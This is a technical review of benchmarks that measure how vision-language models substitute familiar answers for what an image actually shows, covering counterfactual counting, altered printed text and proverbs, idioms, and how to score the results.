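
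The models gave the familiar count more often when the edit removed a part (64% to 67% of the time) than when it added parts (22% to 36%). A cat with three legs is thus a harder test than a cat with three tails. A test set with only additions will make a model look better than one with only removals, so testers should include both and report the results separately.

The highest scores on any of the three sets come from HoloCount, which Deng and colleagues posted in July 2026. On its counterfactual subset, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was right 73.6% of the time and Gemini 3 Flash Preview 69.9%. Kimi K2.6, an open model from China, scored 48.5%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 35.0%, and the older Gemma 3 27B scored 20.2%.

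Deng and colleagues suggest that Gemini's architecture has a mechanism that favours the image over the linguistic prior, but their results don't establish this. A Gemini image model made the pictures, which could give the Gemini models an advantage. Gemini 3.1 Pro may also just be better at counting. On images crowded with synthetic symbols, where no familiar count exists, it gave the exact count 49% of the time, compared with 4% for Kimi K2.6.

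Another part of HoloCount provides contrary evidence. When asked about an object that was not in the image, Gemini 3.1 Pro correctly answered zero only 55.2% of the time, the lowest score of all the models. If it generally favored the image over its expectations, that should have helped here too. Factual images for the same 163 subjects would make it easier to tell whether Gemini resists the prior or counts more accurately.

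### Why one average is 17% and another 49.5%

No model appears in both VLMBias and CounterCount, so the difference between their averages, 17% in 2025 and 49.5% in 2026, does not measure how much models have improved. Some of the difference is probably progress, since GPT-5 scored 30.72% on the same images on which the earlier models averaged 17.05%.

The answer format explains little of the gap between the VLMBias and CounterCount scores. VLMBias requires the model to produce a number, while the main CounterCount score comes from questions with four options. When Alzahrani and colleagues removed the options, average accuracy on counterfactual images fell only from 49.5% to 46.8%. Reasoning should have raised the VLMBias scores, since three of the five models tested there reasoned before answering, and turning reasoning on in CounterCount raised the accuracy of four open models by an average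 of 3.8 points. Image size is also a weak explanation, because the VLMBias average rose only from 15.4% to 18.3% between the smallest and largest versions of the pictures.

The evidence about the images themselves is stronger, because the same model did far better on one collection of altered objects than on another. Qwen2.5-VL 72B scored 13.9% on VLMBias and 36.8% on the counterfactual subset of HoloCount. Without the illusions and grids, its VLMBias average drops to 4.8%.

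The models in VLMBias averaged 9.25% on flags, and GPT-5 reached 25.83%, while the models in CounterCount averaged 78%. The way the flags were altered may explain the gap. VLMBias flags differ from the originals by one star or stripe, often among a dozen or more, while one CounterCount example is a Japanese flag with two red circles instead of one. Both contradict a familiar count, but the Japanese flag requires hardly any counting, and the change fills much of the picture.

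Vo and colleagues also made some of their images difficult on purpose. In early trials, models such as o4-mini could count the four stripes of an altered Adidas logo on a white background. The researchers then placed the logos on shoes and cars, expecting the familiar setting to encourage the familiar answer of three. This is a legitimate way to study the failure, but it means the logo score measures performance on hard cases rather than typical ones.

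The size of the edit may also matter. VLMBias usually changes a count by one, while CounterCount includes a giraffe with five heads and a unicorn with four horns. A larger change is presumably harder to overlook, but confirming this would require comparing small and large edits to the same subjects.

None of this fully explains the results for the animals in VLMBias. The five models were right only 2.12% of the time, and GPT-5 4.76%, even though three and five are small numbers and an added leg should be easier to notice than a missing one. Possible causes are the position of the extra leg, in the middle of the body and close to the others, and the strength of the association between animals and their usual number of legs. Running the CounterCount models on these 91 animals would show whether newer models still fail on them, and moving the extra leg to a more conspicuous place would test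 whether its position matters.

A single accuracy figure for a model means little without the test set, the date and the kind of edit. For example, a model that scores 60% on CounterCount is not necessarily better than one that scores 30% on VLMBias. Comparing them requires testing both on the same images.

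## Testing fixed phrases, idioms and written text

Testers can use much the same method to check whether a familiar phrase overrides the printed text. They change one word or a few letters of the phrase, show the result in clear print, and ask the model to write down exactly what is there. The correct answer is certain because the tester chose the wording, whereas with a generated picture it can be in doubt.

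The kind of alteration determines what the test measures. A model can correct "fodner" to "fonder" from its knowledge of spelling, without knowing any proverb. But if another real word that fits the sentence replaces "fonder", a model is likely to restore the original only if it knows the phrase.

### An altered proverb

Suppose a photograph shows a sign reading "Absence makes the heart grow heavy", instead of the proverb's usual "fonder", and a tester asks a model to write out the words exactly as they appear. This hypothetical example illustrates the test design.

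The response "Absence makes the heart grow fonder" would count towards the bias rate. "Heavier" would be wrong but is not the familiar answer, and "heary" would be an ordinary misreading. To show that "fonder" is an override, the tester needs several controls:

- *The words alone.* Ask the model to complete "Absence makes the heart grow" without an image, to check that it has memorised the proverb.
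- *The factual image.* Show the same sign with the usual ending, to check that the model can read it.
- *The altered word alone.* Crop the picture to "heavy" and ask for the word. Asking for the last word of the whole sign is also useful, but leaves the rest of the proverb in view, so a wrong answer could still come from the phrase.
- *A neutral sentence.* Put "heavy" at the end of a sentence with no stock ending, in the same lettering, to see how often the model misreads it anyway.
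- *A typed copy.* Give the model the altered sentence as text and ask it to copy it. If it writes "fonder" here too, the failure does not depend on the image.

Very few studies alter proverbs or quotations inside images, so little is known about how often models restore the original wording. The closest evidence comes from tests that alter sums, signs and words in running text.

In *DiploMat*, Kawakatsu and Ishiyama (2026) used similar controls with handwritten arithmetic. They assembled false equations, such as 37 × 9 = 533, from recorded pen strokes and asked models to transcribe them. A model that wrote 333, the correct product, had repaired the equation. Because a model that reads handwriting poorly will sometimes mistake a 5 for a 3, they also used each model's other misreadings to estimate how many repairs would happen by accident.

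In the main test, nine of ten open models made clearly more than twice the expected number of repairs. GPT-6 Luna made 31 in 900 readings, against 4.0 expected, and Claude Opus 5.5 made 11, against 1.6. GPT-6.1 Sol made 10, against 2.9, which was too few to be conclusive. All ten open models also repaired digits that they read correctly when asked for the digit alone. Given the false equations as typed text, they repaired at most 0.7%.

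These results are good evidence that recent models sometimes write what they expect instead of what they can see. They don't show how models treat proverbs, because a model can calculate a product it has never seen in print. The low rates also suggest that a test of proverbs may need a large sample. If a model restored 3% of altered proverbs, a test with 100 signs would produce only about three cases.

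### Altered signs and running text

Liu, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *When Semantics Mislead Vision*, edited photographs of signs so that "MOTEL" became "MMOTEL" and "PULL" became "PULLa". In the paper's examples, models gave the original words. These edited signs are close to the proverb example, but most of the 1,730 items in the larger accompanying test set, TextHalu-Bench, come from existing photographs with isolated numbers, incomplete words and rare terms. The researchers also favoured difficult pictures, with partly hidden or low-contrast text, for which a wrong answer may be a reasonable guess.

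*Visual Merit or Linguistic Crutch?* (Liang, Ying and colleagues, 2026) replaced whole words in printed pages and tested DeepSeek-OCR, a model that compresses a page into a small number of visual tokens before reading it. In one passage, "Speaker" became "Squeaker" and "repeated" became "rebound". The model read "Squeaker" as "Square" and "rebound" as "rebroadcast". Both errors replace an odd word with one that seems more plausible, but neither restores the original, so they would not count towards the bias rate.

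The replacements lowered average precision from 88.0% to 76.8% in the most compressed of the three modes tested, but only from 97.9% to 97.3% in the least compressed. Liang and colleagues conclude that the model relies on language when visual tokens are scarce. But a wrong answer under heavy compression may be only a guess, as with the blurred video of finger skateboarding. The small drop in the least compressed mode is more relevant to whether language overrides visual evidence, and it suggests that altered words in ordinary prose cause this model little trouble when it can read them.

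### FaithC4

The most detailed test of altered printed text is FaithC4, which Lee, Ak and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?* in July 2026. It consists of 1,455 single-page documents: 500 in English, 500 in Chinese and 455 in Korean. The researchers took web text, altered about 5% of the characters, and rendered each page in a clear 9-point font. They made three kinds of alteration, each on separate copies of the pages:

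- *Scrambled* words keep their first and last letters while the others change places, so "standard" becomes "sdanartd". Four-letter words can change throughout.
- *Random* words have every letter replaced, so "standard" becomes "xkpmewqi".
- *Visually similar* words have letters replaced by lookalikes, so "standard" becomes "stsndord".

Chinese has no scrambled version because it does not put spaces between words.

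The study covers 15 systems. Eight are general-purpose vision-language models, and five are vision-language models specialised in optical character recognition (OCR), which converts images of text into digital text. The other two, Tesseract and docTR, are traditional OCR programs without a language backbone.

The main measure is the word error rate, which is the number of words that a system substitutes, omits or inserts, divided by the number of words on the page. When Lee and colleagues altered English text, this rate rose by at most 0.72 percentage points for the traditional programs, 3.42 for the specialised models and 6.90 for the general-purpose ones.

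A higher error rate alone does not show that a model is restoring familiar words, so the researchers sorted the errors on scrambled words by whether the output matched the original word, resembled the scrambled one, or did neither. None of the errors by the traditional programs or Gemini 3 Flash matched the original word, compared with 27.35% of Qwen3.5-4B's errors and 58.63% of olmOCR-2-7B's.

Lee and colleagues describe these figures as shares of all scrambled words, but they must be shares of the misread ones, because the categories add up to 100% without counting any correct readings. They also report that Qwen3.5-4B misread only 3.00% of scrambled words, so it cannot have restored 27% of them. Multiplying each system's misreading rate by the share of misread words it restored gives an estimate of the share of all scrambled words it restored, which is close to the bias rate.

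| System | Type | Rise in word error rate (points) | Scrambled words misread | Misread words restored to the original | Estimated share of all scrambled words restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5-4B | General | 6.90 | 10.40% | 46.37% | 4.8% |
| olmOCR-2-7B | Specialised | 3.42 | 4.81% | 58.63% | 2.8% |
| Gemma 4 E2B | General | 3.44 | 5.54% | 35.45% | 2.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | General | 3.31 | 3.95% | 31.33% | 1.2% |
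| Gemma 4 E4B | General | 2.44 | 3.92% | 30.25% | 1.2% |
| LightOnOCR-2-1B | Specialised | 1.40 | 1.96% | 53.69% | 1.1% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | General | 2.29 | 3.00% | 27.35% | 0.8% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | General | 1.94 | 3.37% | 23.99% | 0.8% |
| DeepSeek-OCR-2 | Specialised | 2.47 | 5.95% | 13.52% | 0.8% |
| PaddleOCR-VL-1.5 | Specialised | 3.19 | 4.03% | 7.87% | 0.3% |
| MinerU2.5-Pro | Specialised | 0.61 | 1.15% | 16.16% | 0.2% |
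| Gemini 2.5 Flash | General | 0.97 | 3.49% | 1.65% | 0.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | General | 0.13 | 0.60% | 0% | 0% |
| Tesseract | Traditional | 0.17 | 0.69% | 0% | 0% |
| docTR | Traditional | 0.12 | 0.80% | 0% | 0% |

Restoring a word is therefore a common kind of error for many of these models, but a rare response overall.

The instruction may also have encouraged some of these corrections. The general-purpose models were asked only to extract the text, and a helpful transcriber might fix an obvious typo. In a follow-up with two models, Lee and colleagues warned that the page might contain scrambled words and asked for an exact transcription. This cut the rise in word error rate from 2.04 to 1.07 points for Qwen3-VL-4B and from 1.48 to 1.04 for Qwen3.5-4B. The starting figures differ from those in the main results, so these numbers can only be compared within the follow-up. Testers who want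 an exact reading can reduce these errors by asking for one, but some will remain.

There is similar evidence from real documents. Gardella, Mariño and colleagues (2026), in *When Low CER is Not Enough*, asked models to transcribe typewritten pages from the archives of Uruguay's military dictatorship and to preserve the spelling. Qwen 3.6 corrected the misspelling "avejas" but kept another, "permamentes". It also had the lowest median error rates of the 18 configurations tested, so a good overall score can hide such corrections. However, the pages are worn microfilm scans, and the spelling analysis is based on selected examples rather than a count.

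### Does restoration follow the strength of the prior?

Lee and colleagues argue that a stronger linguistic prior produces more rewriting. They expect traditional OCR to rewrite least and general-purpose models most. Specialised models should fall in between, because document training should weaken the prior they inherit from their language backbone.

olmOCR-2-7B and Gemini 3 Flash don't fit. olmOCR is a specialised model, yet it has the highest share of errors that restore the original word. Even by the estimated share of all scrambled words, it comes second. Gemini 3 Flash is a general-purpose model and restored none. LightOnOCR, another specialised model, is also near the top when the measure is the share of errors.

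One possible explanation is that a system's category doesn't reliably show how strong its prior is. olmOCR has 7 billion parameters, the most of any system in the comparison whose size is known, so it may have kept a strong prior despite its specialised training. This can't explain the result for Gemini 3 Flash, which presumably has a strong prior too. Gemini 3 Flash may recognise the letters more accurately, or its training may have rewarded exact transcription.

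The order of the three groups is also much less clear outside English. In Chinese, the error rate of the general-purpose Qwen3-VL-4B did not rise, while Tesseract's rose slightly. In Korean, random letters raised Tesseract's error rate by 3.59 points, more than any other system's, but Tesseract already misread about 40% of Korean words on unaltered pages.

The rise in word error rate did not grow steadily with model size across five sizes of Qwen3.5 and four of Qwen3-VL. In both families, the version with 2 billion parameters had the smallest average rise.

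The results do support the narrower claim that systems without a language backbone did not restore scrambled words, while most systems with one sometimes did. To test whether a stronger prior leads to more restoration, researchers would have to measure each model's prior with a text-only query.

### Errors in unaltered words

Models also made more errors on unaltered words when other words on the page had been altered. With scrambling, Qwen3-VL-4B's error rate on unaltered words rose from 0.40% to 2.93%, a factor of 7.3. The rate rose by a factor of about 6 for Qwen3.5-4B, about 9 for olmOCR-2-7B, and only 1.2 for Gemini 3 Flash. Lee and colleagues suggest that these errors and the restored words have a common cause. If so, the unaltered words on an altered page are not a safe baseline, and a tester should compare the page with a separate factual copy.

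Another part of the study raises a doubt about the size of this effect. When the researchers highlighted a single scrambled word and asked Qwen3-VL-4B to read it, the model was wrong about 31% of the time. On full pages, it was reportedly wrong on only 3.95% of scrambled words, which is a large gap even though the two tasks differ.

Errors assigned to the wrong words could be responsible. A program has to align the model's output with the correct text to assign each error to a word, and a slip of one position would move an error from a scrambled word to its neighbour. Scrambled words make up 7.3% of the English text. If the model misread 31% of them, they would add about 2.2 points to the word error rate, or two-thirds of the 3.31-point rise. Unaltered words would then account for much less of the rise, and the table's estimates of restored words would be too low. Checking the alignment by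 hand on a few pages would show whether this happened.

### Word length and the layers of the model

In the single-word test, Qwen3-VL-4B gave the original word for 4.9% of scrambled words and 6.0% of words with lookalike letters, but for none of the words replaced with random letters. Random strings contain no clue to the original word, so the model would have had to restore it from context alone, which it never did in this test.

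The model wrongly restored short scrambled words more often than long ones: 18 of the 208 with four to six letters, two of the 63 with seven letters, and none of the 138 longer ones. Lee and colleagues describe a sharp cutoff at eight letters. The difference between short and long words is convincing, but with only 20 restored words, the exact position of the cutoff is uncertain. Tests of set phrases should therefore have separate scores for altered letters in short and long words. The cutoff may not apply when one real word replaces another.

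The researchers then compared the model's internal activity for the original and altered versions of each word. They recorded this activity at the last token of the prompt, just before the model began its answer, in every fourth layer and in the last of the 36 layers. The two versions produced nearly identical activity through layer 12 and diverged from layer 16 onwards. On a scale where 1 means the same direction, similarity in the last layer averaged 0.60 for scrambled words, 0.47 for lookalikes and 0.32 for random letters.

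When the researchers divided the scrambled words into four equal groups by how much their activity in the last layer had changed, 19 of the 20 restored words fell into the group with the least change. They made up about 19% of that group. The study gives 4.66%, apparently because it divided by all the scrambled words.

Lee and colleagues conclude that the model restores a word when the alteration barely changes the model's internal representation of it. But at the last layer the model is about to produce its answer, so if it is going to write "standard" for both the original and the scrambled version, its activity there should be similar for both. The similarity may therefore be a result of the restoration and not its cause. Stronger evidence would be a difference in earlier layers that predicted which words the model would restore.

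They also found that the model attended more to scrambled words than to the originals, in both early and late layers, and interpret this as the model detecting the alteration but not using it in its answer. Liu, Shu and colleagues report that layers that attend more to the written text favour the wrong word less. The findings seem to conflict, but the first compares words within the same layer, while the second compares different layers. Neither study changed the attention to test whether the answer would change too.

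### Idioms used literally and figuratively

Idiom tests usually leave the wording intact and test whether a system understands it. The best-known example with images is AdMIRe, a competition that Pickard, Villavicencio and colleagues (2025) describe in *SemEval-2025 Task 1*. A system receives a sentence containing an expression such as "bad apple", which may mean a troublemaker or a rotten fruit, and ranks five images by how well they match the meaning in that sentence. Two images show the figurative meaning, two show the literal one, and one is unrelated. The first edition had 100 English and 55 Portuguese expressions.

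*PolyFrame at MWE-2026 AdMIRe 2* (Hosseini-Kivanani, 2026) began with a baseline that used CLIP to match the sentence with the images. It ranked the best image first for four of the 15 English development items (26.7%) and one of the 15 test items (6.7%). Guessing would get three right on average in each set, and with so few items the percentages are imprecise. Hosseini-Kivanani attributes the failures to a bias towards literal images.

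Replacing the idiom with a plain paraphrase raised the development score to 60.0% (nine of 15 items). A team in the 2025 competition had done the same, replacing "dirty money" with "illegal money". The gain fits the explanation, since a paraphrase removes the words that a literal image would match. But there is no corresponding test score, and the paraphrases come from a handmade list of about 50 common English idioms.

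The second competition provides better evidence of the pull toward literal meanings because it reports literal and idiomatic uses separately. *MWE-2026 Shared Task* (Arslan, Wilkens and colleagues, 2026) extended the task to 15 languages other than English, with about 60 expressions in each. The final PolyFrame system chose the best image for 57% of literal sentences but only 16% of idiomatic ones, below the 20% expected from guessing. Its paraphrase list helped little in these languages. The winning system, which combined GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 67% on literal sentences and 55% on idiomatic ones. One system, VisAffect, had the opposite pattern, with 13% on literal sentences and 47% on idiomatic ones.

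Pickard and colleagues suggest that the bias toward literal readings comes from training on image captions, where people probably use idioms less often. Three teams in their competition noticed the opposite bias in large language models, which tended to read an expression as idiomatic regardless of the sentence. One of these teams asked the model for examples of literal use before showing it the sentence. This raised the model's accuracy from 91.4% to 98.6% in telling literal from idiomatic use.

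Choosing a literal image for an idiom is a different error from completing a stock phrase. A model that reads "fonder" on the altered sign recalls the set wording too readily. A model that picks a picture of a rotten apple when the phrase means a troublemaker makes too little use of the phrase's familiar meaning. Picking a troublemaker when the sentence is about fruit is much closer to an override, because the model follows the usual meaning despite the context. A single accuracy score combines these opposite errors, so only the results for literal sentences bear on whether familiar meanings override the context.

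### The same evidence as text and as an image

In-context evidence can be typed text or an image of the same text. *Same Semantics, Different Outcome* (Lee, Yoon and Kim, 2026) compared the two in 13 models in September 2026. The evidence it used contradicted facts, not set phrases. Memo Trap uses familiar sayings, but only as typed text.

To find each model's default answer, the researchers asked each question five times without any evidence and kept the question only if the model always gave the same answer. They then supplied a passage that supported a different answer, either as typed text or as an image of black text on a white background. They counted a model as following the passage only if it gave the passage's answer in all three attempts.

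The passages came from two datasets. In ConflictQA, a language model wrote new passages supporting the other answer. NQ-Swap contains real passages in which the name or other term that answered the question was replaced.

On each dataset, nine of the 13 models followed the passage more often when it was an image than when it was typed. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed the largest difference in that direction, 32.0 percentage points on ConflictQA and 20.1 on NQ-Swap. The ConflictQA results imply that it followed the image about 53% of the time and the typed text about 21%. But for seven models, the ConflictQA difference was under 5 points in either direction. Two older LLaVA models followed the typed text more often on both datasets, by 9 to 29 points.

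Lee, Yoon and Kim present this as a reversal of the usual finding that multimodal models rely more on text than on images, but the reversal applies only to pictures of text. A picture of a paragraph contains the same words as the typed version, whereas a photograph of a purple banana requires the model to recognise a colour.

How a model prepares the image can also change the result. When Qwen2.5-VL 7B received images resized and divided the way LLaVA does it, its preference on NQ-Swap switched from the image to the typed text. The smaller views may have made the passage harder to read, in which case the switch would reflect legibility more than trust.

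In another experiment, the models received a typed passage and an image together, each supporting a different wrong answer. Reversing their order changed which format was favoured in eight of the 13 models on ConflictQA and six on NQ-Swap. (The second figure may be seven, since the study's tables are inconsistent about the direction for Qwen2.5-VL 7B.) Many of the open models favoured whichever came last.

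These results need not conflict with those of Kawakatsu and Ishiyama, whose models copied typed equations almost perfectly but corrected some of the handwritten ones. A model can copy a false sentence exactly and still ignore it when answering a question. The typed version of the altered proverb is therefore a good control for exact reading, but it would not show whether the model uses the sign as evidence.

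A tester comparing the two formats should keep the wording, question and position in the prompt the same. The altered word should also look like the words around it. Lee, Yoon and Kim found that colouring or highlighting only the answer in the image changed the results much more than doing the same to the whole passage. A sign with "heavy" in red would probably be an easier test than one in plain lettering.

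## Wording the question and scoring the answers

A question about a counterfactual image can be neutral, such as "How many legs does this animal have?", or leading, such as "Is this an animal with 4 legs?" The leading question states the familiar answer, so the model only has to answer "yes". If the animal has five legs, a wrong "yes" could come from the wording as well as from what the model has learned about animals.

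### Both kinds of question on the same images

Vo and colleagues asked neutral and leading questions about the images in VLMBias. For counting, the neutral questions were "How many legs does this animal have?" and "Count the legs of this animal". When asked the leading question, the five models were right about every unmodified image but only 25.11% of the counterfactual ones, with scores ranging from 20.63% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 29.61% for o4-mini. They conclude that the models are too biased to recognise that the subject has changed.

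That conclusion is too strong because, as in Fang and colleagues' checks, a habit of saying "yes" could produce the same pattern. "Yes" was correct for every unmodified image and wrong for every counterfactual one. The models said "no" to about a quarter of the counterfactual images and to none of the unmodified ones, so they sometimes noticed the change. Their "yes" answers to the other three quarters could come from relying on the familiar answer, a habit of saying "yes", or both. Also asking "Is this an animal with 5 legs?" would help separate these explanations, because a model with the habit would say "yes" to both questions, while one that follows the familiar answer would say "no" to five legs.

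The leading questions are also less clear than the counting questions. A puma with an extra leg still belongs to a four-legged species. Another question was whether the logos on a pair of shoes were Adidas logos, and a person might reasonably say yes even if the logos had four stripes.

A neutrally worded question can still suggest a number through its example answer. The counting prompts in VLMBias end with an example of the answer format, and the number in it is always 9. That is also the usual number of rows on a Sudoku grid, one of the boards in the test. The models did just as badly on Go boards, where the usual number is 19, so the example can't explain the whole result. Varying the example would still be a sensible precaution.

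Naming the subject could also prompt the familiar answer. Alzahrani and colleagues replaced names such as "parrot" with general words such as "animal" in the CounterCount questions, and accuracy and bias rate barely changed. They infer that recognising the subject in the picture triggers the familiar count. When Vo and colleagues added the subject's name to the image, accuracy fell by 2 to 6 points.

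### Earlier designs with leading text

Several earlier test sets put the familiar claim in the text. Their scores are now mainly of historical interest, but they deal with the problem in different ways.

In *HallusionBench*, Guan, Liu and colleagues (2023) used 1,129 yes-or-no questions and 346 images, about half of which they had edited to change the correct answer. They asked the same question about the original and the edited image. When a question could be answered without a picture, such as whether New Mexico is larger than Texas, they also asked it with no image. Their strictest measure, question-pair accuracy, gives credit only if the model answers every version correctly, so a model that always says "yes" gets no credit when the edit changes the answer. GPT-4V scored 31.42%, and the other models scored below 16%. Random guessing would earn credit on a quarter of the questions with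 two versions and an eighth of those with three, so the weaker models did roughly as well as chance.

Liu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *PhD*, asked two opposite questions about each of 750 counterfactual images. For a car with square wheels, these were "Does the car have square wheels?" and "Does the car have round wheels?" The score, called the PhD Index, is the harmonic mean of the accuracies on the two kinds of question:

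PhD Index = 2 × A(yes) × A(no) / [A(yes) + A(no)]

Here A(yes) is accuracy on questions whose correct answer is "yes", and A(no) is accuracy on the others. A model with an A(yes) of 90% and an A(no) of 30% has an ordinary accuracy of 60% but an index of 0.45. A model that always answers "yes" has an index of zero.

The correction mattered for the models of the time. The correct answer to half of the questions was "yes", but ten open models answered "yes" 69% of the time on average. GPT-4o did so 46% of the time. The models' ranking on the index was almost exactly the reverse of their ranking by how often they answered "yes", with a correlation of −0.99. Some of this correlation is built in, since the index and the rate of "yes" answers depend on the same two accuracies.

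Liu and colleagues also tested the effect of misleading text. They placed a passage before questions about ordinary photographs and told the models to follow the image if the two disagreed. LLaVA-1.5 scored 0.443 without a passage, 0.082 when part of the passage was loosely inaccurate, and 0.011 when the passage contradicted the image. It scored 0.534 on the counterfactual images, which had no passage. For this older model, a false statement in the prompt was evidently a much bigger problem than an unusual picture. A test that combines misleading text with an unusual picture cannot show how much the picture contributed.

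In *Probing Visual Language Priors in VLMs*, Luo, Cao and colleagues (2025) ran their questions with and without leading text, an opening sentence stating a fact that points to the familiar answer. Their test set, ViLP, has 300 questions, 17 of which involve proverbs. Each question has three images, and the familiar answer is correct for only one of them.

Without an image, this sentence had the intended effect, raising the rate at which GPT-4o gave the familiar answer from 71.33% to 92.33%. With the counterfactual images, however, GPT-4o scored higher with the sentence (66.17%) than without it (56.00%), as did 18 of the 24 models in the study. LLaVA-1.5 13B was one of the exceptions, falling from 41.50% to 35.33% when the sentence was added.

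Luo and colleagues suggest that the sentence clarifies what the question is about. This is plausible, because the model has to answer in one word, and saying that a ball is a sphere shows that the word should be a shape. The sentence therefore adds both pressure and information. Testing a sentence that mentions shape without naming one would help separate the two effects.

### The staged checks in VLind-Bench

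Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *VLind-Bench*, also used statements of the familiar claim, but they ruled out some other explanations first. Each of their 302 items has four stages. At each stage the model judges one true and one false statement, and it passes only if it gets both right. For an image of the Statue of Liberty holding a sword, the stages are:

1. *Commonsense knowledge:* The model sees an ordinary picture of the statue. It judges, on the basis of common sense, the statements that the statue holds a torch and that it holds a sword.
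2. *Visual perception:* The model sees the counterfactual image and judges whether the statue is there and whether an umbrella is there.
3. *Commonsense bias:* The model sees the counterfactual image along with a sentence that says the statue is holding a sword instead of a torch. It judges the torch and sword statements again, with an instruction to forget common sense.
4. *Language prior:* The model repeats the third stage without the sentence.

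The final score is a model's accuracy at the fourth stage, counting only the items it passed at the first three. This can greatly change how models compare. LLaVA-1.5 13B and InstructBLIP 7B had almost the same ordinary accuracy at the fourth stage, 20.9% and 21.0%. On items that had passed the first three checks, LLaVA scored 42.0% and InstructBLIP 14.6%. InstructBLIP therefore did better on items where it had failed a check than on items where it had passed all three, which suggests that some of its correct answers were luck.

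The third stage is also useful on its own, because the added sentence states the unusual fact in text, as in-context evidence. LLaVA-1.5 13B passed this stage on only 40.9% of the items for which it had the required knowledge, so the failure wasn't specific to images.

The first two checks are weaker than they look. In the first, as in the VLMBias knowledge check, the picture shows the answer. When Lee and colleagues used a plain white image instead, GPT-4o's score fell from 93.0% to 85.1%, although the blank image may have confused the model. The second check covers the statue but not the sword it is holding, so a model that can't make out the sword could still pass.

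### What each measure hides

Four measures cover most of what a tester needs to report:

- *Counterfactual accuracy* is the share of counterfactual items that the model answers correctly. It does not show what the wrong answers were, or whether the model can do the task on ordinary images.
- *The accuracy gap* is factual accuracy minus counterfactual accuracy on paired images. A model can have a small gap because it does badly on both.
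- *The bias rate*, the share of all counterfactual responses that give the familiar answer, shows how often the failure may have occurred. It says nothing about other errors.
- *The familiar answer's share of errors* is the number of familiar answers divided by the number of wrong answers on counterfactual items. It describes the kind of mistake a model makes, but not how often it makes one.

The last measure follows from two of the others:

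share of errors = bias rate / (1 − counterfactual accuracy)

*CDH-Bench* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reported enough to compare all four. It tested eight models on 300 image pairs with unusual counts, relations and attributes. The table shows the results for four-option questions. The bias rates follow from the formula.

| Model | Counterfactual accuracy | Factual accuracy | Gap in points | Familiar share of errors | Bias rate |
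|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 81.67% | 89.00% | 7.33 | 58.18% | 10.7% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 74.37% | 95.55% | 21.18 | 81.69% | 20.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite Preview | 71.67% | 94.33% | 22.67 | 71.76% | 20.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 66.00% | 87.33% | 21.33 | 74.51% | 25.3% |
| Doubao Seed 1.8 | 64.67% | 91.67% | 27.00 | 77.36% | 27.3% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 64.67% | 94.00% | 29.33 | 85.85% | 30.3% |
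| GPT-5.4 | 58.86% | 94.65% | 35.79 | 73.17% | 30.1% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 53.33% | 94.33% | 41.00 | 78.57% | 36.7% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash has a slightly smaller gap between factual and counterfactual accuracy than Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, but it is less accurate on both kinds of image. Chen and colleagues also divide the gap by factual accuracy. On that measure the two models are nearly equal, at 24.4% and 24.0%, even though their counterfactual accuracy differs by almost six points.

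The share of errors that are familiar answers can also be misleading. Qwen3.5-Plus has a higher share than GPT-5.4 but gave the familiar answer much less often, because it made fewer mistakes overall. A tester who wants to know how often users will get the familiar answer needs the bias rate.

The average gap in CDH-Bench was 25.20 points with four-option questions and 16.39 with yes-or-no questions. Chen and colleagues attribute the difference to direct competition between the correct and the familiar answer, but guessing could produce nearly all of it.

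Suppose a model detects the decisive detail in a share k of the images and otherwise guesses, with probability g of being right. Its accuracy is k + (1 − k)g, so the accuracy gap between factual and counterfactual images is (1 − g) times the difference in k between them. Since g is a half for yes-or-no questions and a quarter for questions with four options, the same difference in k gives a gap 1.5 times as large with four options. Multiplying the yes-or-no gap of 16.39 by 1.5 gives 24.6, close to the 25.20 observed with four options. Real models don't guess at random, as the high shares of familiar errors show, but gaps from the two formats still can't be compared directly.

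The share of errors that give the familiar answer is meaningless for yes-or-no questions, where it is always 100% because the only wrong answer is the familiar one. Chen and colleagues leave it out of their main yes-or-no results but seem to have included it in their combined scores for the Qwen3-VL family. The smallest Instruct model has a share of 73.53% with four options and 86.76% overall, which is the midpoint between 73.53% and 100%, so the four-option figure is the one to use.

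### Working out the familiar answer's share of errors

In VLMBias, 17.05% of the answers were correct, 75.70% were the familiar answer and 7.25% were neither. The familiar answer therefore made up about 91% of the wrong answers (75.70 / 82.95). The other shares in the table are calculated the same way. "Familiar objects" means the animals, logos, flags, chess pieces and game boards. For the patterned grids, the "familiar" answer is the number that the surrounding cells predict.

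| Results | Correct | Familiar | Other | Familiar share of errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLMBias, all seven domains | 17.05% | 75.70% | 7.25% | 91% |
| VLMBias, familiar objects | 9.20% | 87.48% | 3.32% | 96% |
| VLMBias, patterned grids | 22.44% | 43.45% | 34.11% | 56% |
| CounterCount, four options | 49.5% | 39.1% | 11.4% | 77% |
| CounterCount, open-ended | 46.8% | 39.3% | 13.9% | 74% |

Most edits in VLMBias change a count by one. If a model miscounted by one and was equally likely to go too high or too low, half of its errors would match the familiar answer by chance. For familiar objects, the share is 96%, which is too high for ordinary miscounting to explain.

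The 56% for the grids is close to half, so it is only weak evidence that the surrounding pattern influenced the answers, and many of the errors may be plain miscounts. It is not evidence of a linguistic prior, because Vo and colleagues invented the patterns.

Even 96% does not establish the cause for the familiar objects, because a model that overlooks a dog's fifth leg will also count four. Removals are more informative, because overlooking a part cannot turn three legs into four. In CounterCount, the bias rate was much higher for removals than for additions, which is hard to explain by overlooked parts alone.

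The CounterCount shares are lower than those in VLMBias, but they are not necessarily weaker evidence. With four options, a model that chose randomly among the three wrong ones would pick the familiar count in a third of its errors, but the actual share was 77%. In the open-ended format, many edits change the count by more than one, so a small miscount is less likely to produce the familiar answer. But about a quarter of the open-ended errors did not match the familiar count, and the linguistic prior does not account for those.

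Removing the options lowered the share of errors that matched the familiar answer from 77% to 74%, while the bias rate stayed almost the same. The share fell because the models made more errors of other kinds, not because they gave the familiar answer less often.

### Scoring mistakes and how they show

**Options that hint at the answer.** Listing "five" as an option suggests to a model that five legs are possible. The way testers choose the wrong options can also help a model guess the correct one. In CounterCount, for example, a usual count of two and an edited count of four produce the options two, three, four and five. Under the published rules, the largest option is never correct. Running the questions with their options but without the image shows how often a model can find the edited count from the text alone.

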